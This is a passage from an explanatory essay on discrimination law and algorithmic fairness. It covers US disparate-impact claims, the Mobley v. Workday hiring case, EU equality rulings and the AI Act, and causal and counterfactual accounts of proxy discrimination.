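Some employers seem to be moving that way. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that fewer new clients have asked labour economists for broad audits in recent years. Others have advised firms to keep collecting data, because a firm without data can't defend itself in a lawsuit.

### What people can still sue over

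The Justice Department's opinions do not bind courts, and neither those opinions nor the FTC's statement changes an Act of Congress. The law firm Reed Smith stresses in *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* that private lawsuits over hiring remain fully available. The table shows where claims over unintended results stood under federal law in early December 2026.

| Decision | Traits | Can a private person sue over unintended results? |
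|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, under the 1991 Act |
| Hiring | Age, from 40 | Yes for employees, but courts disagree about applicants |
| Housing, including mortgages | Race, sex, disability and others | Yes, by a Supreme Court decision of 2015 |
| Other consumer credit | Race, sex, age and others | Unsettled, and the CFPB, Justice Department and FTC all argue that the answer is no |

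The last row is unsettled because the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. At least one federal appeals court has accepted liability for unequal results under the credit law, and others have assumed it without deciding. A mortgage lender therefore still has to justify unequal results, while a credit card company may not have to.

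The loss of federal enforcement matters even where private claims survive, because proving a disparate impact requires data on thousands of applicants. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and an agency investigating a company can demand the data more easily than an individual who doesn't yet know whether there is a case.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) summarises several state and local laws that address part of this question. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by pointing out that an automated system was involved, though the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing. New York City requires a yearly independent audit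 of automated hiring tools, but the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective.

These laws can change quickly. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. It was due to take effect at the end of June 2026, but the state replaced it with another act in May.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on automated hiring began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

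Workday argued that it was not the employer. The court agreed that Workday was not an employment agency either, but ruled that it could be liable as the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). If suppliers were immune, rejected applicants would have to sue every employer separately over the same program.

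In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go forward for applicants aged 40 or over across the country, under the low standard that applies at that stage. The court reasoned that Workday's use of its system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants amounted to a single policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination lets employees but not job applicants sue over disparate impact, as two appeals courts elsewhere have held. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), a trade publication. The Justice Department's June opinion does not directly affect the age claim, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age from it. Employers have an easier defence in age cases than under Title VII, since they need only show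 that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

In its public defence, Workday told HR Dive that its tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". If true, this would be a good answer to a claim of deliberate discrimination, but it does not answer a disparate-impact claim, which is about the unequal results of a practice that looks neutral.

The disability claim concerns proxies. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's version in March because it gave no facts about how the software could disadvantage people with a physical disability. The plaintiffs then amended it to allege that the tools use employment gaps, medical leave and similar patterns that often accompany illnesses such as cancer. On 22 June 2026, Lin let the amended claim proceed, along with claims under California law, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting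 HR hiring tools on notice*. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true, so none of these rulings establishes that Workday's software discriminates. Mills reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and that the hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each person would have to sue alone, and few could afford the statistical evidence needed.

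### European law

The European Union's equality directives also recognize two kinds of discrimination, but neither depends on intent. *Direct discrimination* means treating somebody worse because of a protected trait. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The delivery company would have to explain why it needs the gap rule when a work test would do, and a merely rational reason would not be enough.

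Using some proxies counts as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can become pregnant. It also held that she need not prove the employer was at fault. An employer can rarely justify direct discrimination, so using a program that learned to reject pregnant applicants would be unlawful even if nobody had designed it to do so. Weerts and colleagues think algorithms are most likely to discriminate directly through proxies this closely tied to a trait. Most proxies are much less closely tied to a trait than pregnancy is to sex, and fall under the indirect test.

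A place can also be a proxy. In a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, an electricity company hung the meters six or seven metres up, while meters elsewhere were at about 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district, who did not consider herself Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice held that she could bring a claim because the measure disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. A lender that refuses a whole town is a similar case. The ruling also means that a person can have a claim even if she does not have the trait that the proxy stands for.

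EU law also requires insurers to leave sex out of their prices. A 2004 directive had let member states permit different prices for men and women where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down this exception because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, EU insurers have not been allowed to charge individual customers different prices because of their sex on new contracts, however accurate the statistics. Careful young women, who had paid less for car insurance than young men, were among those disadvantaged by the change.

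The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow insurers to keep using features that are correlated with sex, as long as they are risk factors in their own right. Their example is the size of a car's engine, which can affect the price even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. This sounds like a clear line, but the algebra of the missing trait blurs it. Suppose that a large engine adds €100 a year to the cost of claims, that being a man adds €400, and that men are 70% of the drivers with large engines and 30% of those with small ones. Once the insurer leaves sex out, the best price difference between large and small engines is

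100 + 400 × (0.7 − 0.3) = €260

Engine size is a genuine risk factor, so it passes the Commission's test. But €160 of the €260 is due to sex. An insurer that wanted to charge for the engine alone would have to include sex in its program's training data and then mask it.

European protection also has gaps. The directives cover age only at work, so the young borrowers the lender refused would have no claim under them, although some countries' own laws go further. European law demands more justification than American law, but a claimant may struggle to collect enough facts to make an employer provide it. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that the directives give a rejected job applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, though a court may weigh the employer's refusal to disclose anything.

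The EU's AI Act addresses part of that problem by letting developers use data about the trait. European data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Without an exception, a developer might break the law by recording applicants' ethnicity to test a hiring program for ethnic bias. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They also had to keep the sensitive data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it afterwards. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, extends the permission beyond high-risk systems, with safeguards.

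The permission covers testing and correction. It does not let an employer use ethnicity in choosing whom to hire, or require anyone to collect the data. A separate part of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring and credit-scoring software, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Digital Omnibus postponed that duty for hiring and credit systems until 2 December 2027.

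## Can a trait be separated from the rest of a person at all?

The European rule on car insurance assumes that an insurer can separate a driver's sex from the size of the car's engine and charge only for the engine. To do that, the insurer needs a theory of which facts about drivers depend on their sex. Researchers usually draw this theory as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each fact to the facts it influences.

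### Which paths are acceptable?

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but within departments women were admitted at about the same rate as men, or a slightly higher one. Women had more often applied to departments with few places for the number of applicants. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop causal diagrams, draws this case with three arrows: from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission.

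These invented figures produce the same overall rates with only two departments:

| Applicants | Easier department: applied | Admitted | Harder department: applied | Admitted | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 600 | 360 (60%) | 400 | 80 (20%) | 440 (44%) |
| 1,000 women | 375 | 225 (60%) | 625 | 125 (20%) | 350 (35%) |

If a woman had written "male" on her form and applied to the same department, her chance of admission would have been the same, so the direct effect of sex is zero. The whole gap of 9 percentage points comes from differences in which departments women and men chose.

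Whether the university was impartial then depends on whether that path is acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a feature a *resolving variable* if the trait influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. The university could argue that applicants choose their own departments, but it also decides how many places each department gets. If it had kept some departments small because women preferred them, few people would accept the path, even though the admission figures could be the same.

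Kilbertus and colleagues define "proxy" more narrowly than most researchers do, as a feature, such as a name, that the trait influences and that people have decided should not affect the decision. They describe a sceptic, who objects to any path from the trait to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, and a benevolent observer, who accepts any path unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose a hiring program gives points for a hobby that is more common among men. The sceptic would ask the employer to justify the points, and the benevolent observer would allow them until somebody classed the hobby as a proxy. When a program uses thousands of features, most of which nobody has discussed, the choice between these defaults decides whether most of them are allowed.

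The same paper gives a condition under which deleting a proxy is enough, which is that the proxy has not influenced any other feature. Suppose an interviewer takes 5 points off the score of anyone with a foreign-sounding name, and the employer then deletes the names and gives the scores to a program. The penalty is still in the scores. If *X* is the interview score, *P* is 1 for a foreign-sounding name and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of the name on the score (here −5), the program should use

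*X* − β*P* = *X* + 5*P*

The employer therefore needs the names to give the points back. It also has to know β, which it can't find by comparing the two groups' average scores if the groups differ in other ways.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that an auditor generally can't tell from records alone whether the most accurate program lets a trait influence its decisions in an unacceptable way, even after everyone has agreed which features the trait may acceptably act through. Different causal structures can produce identical records, so the auditor also has to assume something about how the records arose.

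### The same person with a different trait

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed counterfactual fairness, which earlier served as the influence standard. To apply it to one person, an auditor with a causal diagram takes three steps:

1. Estimate the person's background characteristics, such as talent, from what is known about them.
2. Change the trait in the model.
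3. Recalculate everything that depends on the trait, and then the decision.

A woman who applied to the harder department had a 20% chance of admission. Suppose that every woman who chose the easier department would also have chosen it as a man. Then 225 of the 625 women who applied to the harder department would have chosen the easier one if they had been men, because 600 in every 1,000 men chose it and only 375 of the 1,000 women did. The table doesn't show which women these are, so each has a 36% chance of being one of them. If she had been a man, her chance of admission would have been 0.36 × 60% + 0.64 × 20% = 34.4%. The university therefore fails the test, although neither department considered anybody's sex.

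Kusner and colleagues mention a weaker version that allows some paths. In practice, according to Phenomenal World (2019), the analyst keeps only the effects that travel along paths "deemed 'fair,'" so someone still has to decide which paths are fair.

The paper also describes a case in which leaving a trait out creates unfairness where there was none. An insurer knows who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than other drivers. Suppose each of two groups has 100 drivers, of whom 20 are aggressive and drive red cars. In the first group, 40 calm drivers also have red cars, and in the second group none do. Half of the 80 red cars therefore have aggressive drivers. If an aggressive driver costs an extra $300, an insurer that doesn't know which group a driver belongs to adds $150 to the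 price for every red car, so the first group pays an extra $9,000 in total and the second pays an extra $3,000. An insurer that knows the groups adds $100 for a red car in the first group and $300 in the second, so each group pays an extra $6,000.

In another case, a lender that follows counterfactual fairness cannot use even a perfect prediction of who will default. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a racial group, some members will default on loans because they have no income, so race has influenced who defaults. Kusner and colleagues accept that the lender should not base its decisions on actual defaults, and should instead estimate what would have happened without the influence of race.

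Counterfactual fairness comes close to requiring equal acceptance rates. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any program meeting the definition also accepts every group at the same rate. If the groups have the same mix of background characteristics, and nobody's result would change with their group, then the groups' rates must match. But a program with equal rates isn't necessarily counterfactually fair. A college could admit the talented half of the women and the untalented half of the men. The rates would be equal, but everybody's result would flip if their sex were different. Rosenblatt argues that such a program needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair, while *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two are equivalent.

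The first half of the argument is sound wherever its assumption about backgrounds holds. The assumption fails for the town in the first section whose residents mostly share a religion, because their history, rather than each resident's faith, determined where they live. It is much more plausible for sex, which is close to random at birth. So anyone who thinks men and women can fairly succeed at different rates needs to decide which paths to exempt before adopting counterfactual fairness for sex.

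### Is there such a thing as sex on its own?

All of these methods treat a trait as one fact about a person that influences other facts. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this is a mistake about what sex and race are.

They challenge an assumption called *modularity*, which says that each arrow in a diagram stands for a separate mechanism, so an analyst can change one and leave the rest alone. In their test case, religion, someone could draw arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the resurrection, acceptance of the Pope's authority and attendance at Sunday Mass. If modularity held, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. That is absurd, because the beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is. The relation is *constitutive* rather than causal,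 just as August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere rather than a cause of it.

They argue that sex as a social status works like this too. Being a woman in a particular society consists partly in how people there treat women, including which subjects they expect women to study. An analyst might ask how a mathematics department would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied. On this view, that question is about a society where being a woman means something different, so the answer may not show whether the department discriminates in ours.

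Their other argument compares sex with attached earlobes. Rejecting people for having attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but hardly anybody would want a law against it. Sex discrimination is a more serious wrong because sex affects people's work, standing and prospects in so many other ways. The diagram shows these connections as separate effects of sex. Without them, a direct effect of sex on admission would be about as troubling as a direct effect of earlobes.

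If the constitutive view is right, an employer that deletes the word "female" from a résumé removes a label but keeps much of what it refers to. The usual warning about proxies treats a career break as evidence of a person's sex. The constitutive view goes further, because it implies that the break may be part of what it means to be a woman in that labour market.

However, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say their argument doesn't imply that every decision based on such a feature is wrong, and that a moral theory has to settle which ones are. They suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a social category and asking how its meaning would change if the parts changed. This might help people argue about whether a university should treat department choice as resolving, but it doesn't give a developer anything to calculate.

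### Changing the signal and leaving the person alone

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, concludes that the common model of discrimination, which looks for the effect of changing only a person's race, is wrong. If so, it is puzzling that experiments that vary the names on résumés seem to detect discrimination.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, explains convincingly that these experiments change a signal of race, not anybody's race. They give the signal the value it would normally have if the applicant's race were different. Similarly, a dealer can test whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings by listing the same painting as genuine or as a forgery and comparing the offers, without having to turn a forgery into a Rembrandt. The test works even though the value of authenticity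 is a social convention.

Sometimes researchers don't need to change the signal themselves. Weinberger cites a study that compared police traffic stops by day and by night. Officers can't easily see a driver's race in the dark, so if Black drivers make up a larger share of the stops in daylight, race has probably affected whom the officers stop. At St George's, Joe Collier changed the details on one application and exposed the program's racial bias without anyone having to decide what race is.

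Other philosophers and computer scientists defend counterfactuals about race more directly. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues that many views of race as a social construct allow coherent claims about what would have happened to a person if they had been of another race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which do not require modularity. The analyst keeps all the model's laws and asks what earlier circumstances would have had to differ, rather than changing the trait directly. But *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that people first have to choose which alternative worlds to consider, and different choices can give different verdicts.

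Weinberger discusses a case in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests sex discrimination. But a woman married to a woman would also have been fired, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. No experiment can determine which comparison is right.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that seeing someone's race is often not separate from seeing the other relevant facts about them. A recruiter who sees a different name on a résumé may also interpret a year out of work differently. That makes it harder to say what an experiment that changes only the name measures, though an applicant who loses an interview in this way still loses it because of the name.

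The larger problem for automated systems is that Weinberger's account covers cases in which a decision-maker detects race, and sets aside those that depend on indirect proxies. A program that rejects people with career breaks may never detect anybody's sex, and an auditor who swaps "he" for "she" will find no difference in its decisions. The auditor would have to change the career break too, after deciding whether it counts as part of the person's sex or their qualifications. Signal tests can therefore prove that a system is partial, but a system that passes them may still be partial.

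### When does using a proxy count as discrimination?

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that researchers who condemn proxy discrimination often mean different things by it. Three of the main accounts give different answers in cases like these:

| Case | Did somebody intend to affect the group? | Does the feature track the trait and affect the decision? | Does the feature predict only because of the trait? |
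|---|---|---|---|
| A lender takes points off a postal code to avoid Black customers | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A program marks down a women's chess club because past selectors marked down women | No | Yes | Yes |
| An insurer leaves sex out and charges more for large engines | No | Yes | Partly |
| A clinic uses a gene test to predict sickle-cell anaemia | No | Yes | No |

An account based on intention leaves out the chess club case, which is the typical way a learned program goes wrong. An account based on causal role counts any feature that tracks the trait and changes the decision, so it includes all four cases. The gene test counts because the sickle-cell gene is much more common among people of African descent. Tschantz thinks it would be odd to call the test discrimination, because the gene has far more to do with the disease than either has to do with race.

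The third account comes from the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. In Tschantz's version, a feature is a proxy if it stops predicting the outcome once the trait is known, while the trait still predicts the outcome once the feature is known. Among women, chess club membership doesn't help predict whether the old selectors would have accepted someone, so it is a proxy. The gene predicts the disease within every racial group, so it isn't a proxy. The engine is partly a proxy, because €160 of the €260 came from sex.

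For learned programs, I think this account is the most useful because it is based on why a feature gets its weight. An auditor can apply it by training the program with and without the trait and comparing the weights. But the comparison can mislead. Suppose two features predict the outcome and always have the same value. Some methods give each a weight of 0.5 when both are included and give either one a weight of 1 when it is used alone, so each feature looks like a proxy for the other.

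Under this account, the lender that refused 80 reliable young borrowers also did not commit proxy discrimination. Time in the job did predict missed payments among the older borrowers, so its predictive power didn't come from age. The young borrowers were harmed by an inaccurate rule rather than by a proxy. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" covers several related concerns and is a poor basis for deciding which features to ban, because almost every useful feature would meet some version of the definition.

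Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* that whenever a proxy reveals a trait with certainty, it is possible to write two programs that make the same decision about every real person, only one of which uses the trait. In the German credit records they use as an example, everyone who borrowed to buy a car was a man. One program could therefore approve "single men buying cars" and another "single people buying cars", and they would make the same decision about every applicant in the records. Someone who checked only the programs' inputs would fail the first and pass the second.

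People can also be biased without using the trait. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020) that human and machine biases can share a structure in which nothing represents the group. For example, a recruiter who has never formed a belief about older workers might distrust old-fashioned email addresses, long CVs and formal greetings. This recruiter will reject many of the same people as a colleague who believes that old people can't use computers. The recruiter could honestly examine their beliefs and find no prejudice about age, just as a developer could search a program's inputs and find no dates of birth. On Johnson's view, the recruiter and the program are both biased because of the pattern that leads from their inputs to their conclusions.

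This is why sincere denials of bias from recruiters and software companies are such weak evidence. But a pattern of rejections alone can't show that a bias is unfair, since a good eyesight test for pilots rejects many of the same people that a prejudice against the old would.

### Can an accurate criterion be partial?

Many people would call the eyesight test impartial. In their view, a criterion is impartial if it is relevant to the decision and equally accurate for everybody, even when groups fare differently. The selector didn't create the differences between people and judges each person by what they can do. This view fits the ordinary idea of merit and doesn't require anybody to imagine applicants with another sex or race. In Sonna and Grastien's formal version, people with the same *aptitude* for a task must get the same decision, whatever their group.

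This view is hardest to defend in the case of the prejudiced employers, where the criterion is accurate only because someone else discriminated. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 equally qualified people, and employers have left 10 people in A and 30 in B without jobs. In both groups, 90% of the people with jobs would repay a loan, and 50% of those without jobs would. As before, the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it lends only to the people with jobs, 90 from A and 70 from B.

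By the standard of counterfactual fairness, the lender is unfair to the 20 people in B who would have had jobs if they had belonged to A. But lending to them would lose an average of $150 per loan, or $3,000 in total, and half of them would default, which would damage their credit. I think the lender is impartial. The employers wronged these people, and enforcing the law on hiring or paying compensation would be a better remedy than loans that people can't repay.

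Now suppose another employer uses the same fact, being out of work, to decide whom to interview. The 20 people are as qualified as anyone, so here their unemployment reflects only how earlier employers treated them. The employer would pass on the prejudice and hire worse staff than it could have. A criterion can therefore be impartial in one decision and partial in another, even when the data and the gap between groups are the same.

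The view is right as long as "accurate" refers to the thing that matters for the decision, and its defenders tend to assume that it does. The hospital program predicted costs accurately for Black and white patients, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Sonna and Grastien also allow for the signs of aptitude to differ between groups. A reliable 24-year-old can't have spent ten years in one job, so a program that requires the same evidence from everybody can treat equally reliable people unequally.

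### Should reliability and remorse count?

Leaving out differences between people can also be unfair if those differences are relevant. Reliability is probably one of them. Employers have reason to care whether somebody turns up, and a person who has made the effort for years can reasonably expect some credit for it.

Suppose 100 applicants have a gap in their work history, and 50 of them are reliable. If the employer knows nothing else, it has to treat all 100 alike, and if it rejects them, 50 reliable people are turned down because the other 50 are unreliable. References that describe each person's attendance would let the employer tell them apart. Withholding information about reliability from the program to make it impartial would mostly hurt reliable people who don't look reliable.

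According to *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, American constitutional law bars the Virginia Military Institute from using sex as a proxy for whether a student has the "will and capacity" to succeed. Under that rule, the institute can still consider will and capacity if it assesses them in each applicant. Similarly, an employer could reasonably use someone's attendance record, but not a guess from a photograph about how conscientious they are. Even attendance records need careful interpretation, since someone who was away for cancer treatment was not unreliable.

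Remorse is a harder case. Courts in many countries give a lighter sentence to an offender who shows genuine remorse, and there are two reasons to do so. A remorseful person may be less likely to offend again, and may also deserve less punishment. A program trained to predict rearrest can represent only the first reason. If remorse turned out not to predict rearrest, the program would give it no weight, and a court that followed the program would drop the second reason without anybody deciding to.

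That is a good reason to consider remorse in sentencing, but a poor reason to have software score it. A wrongly convicted defendant has nothing to regret and will get a low score for saying so. A system would also have to judge remorse from words, a voice or a face, and in tests language models have judged defendants more harshly because of their dialect. Judges also misread people, but a judge can ask a defendant what they meant.
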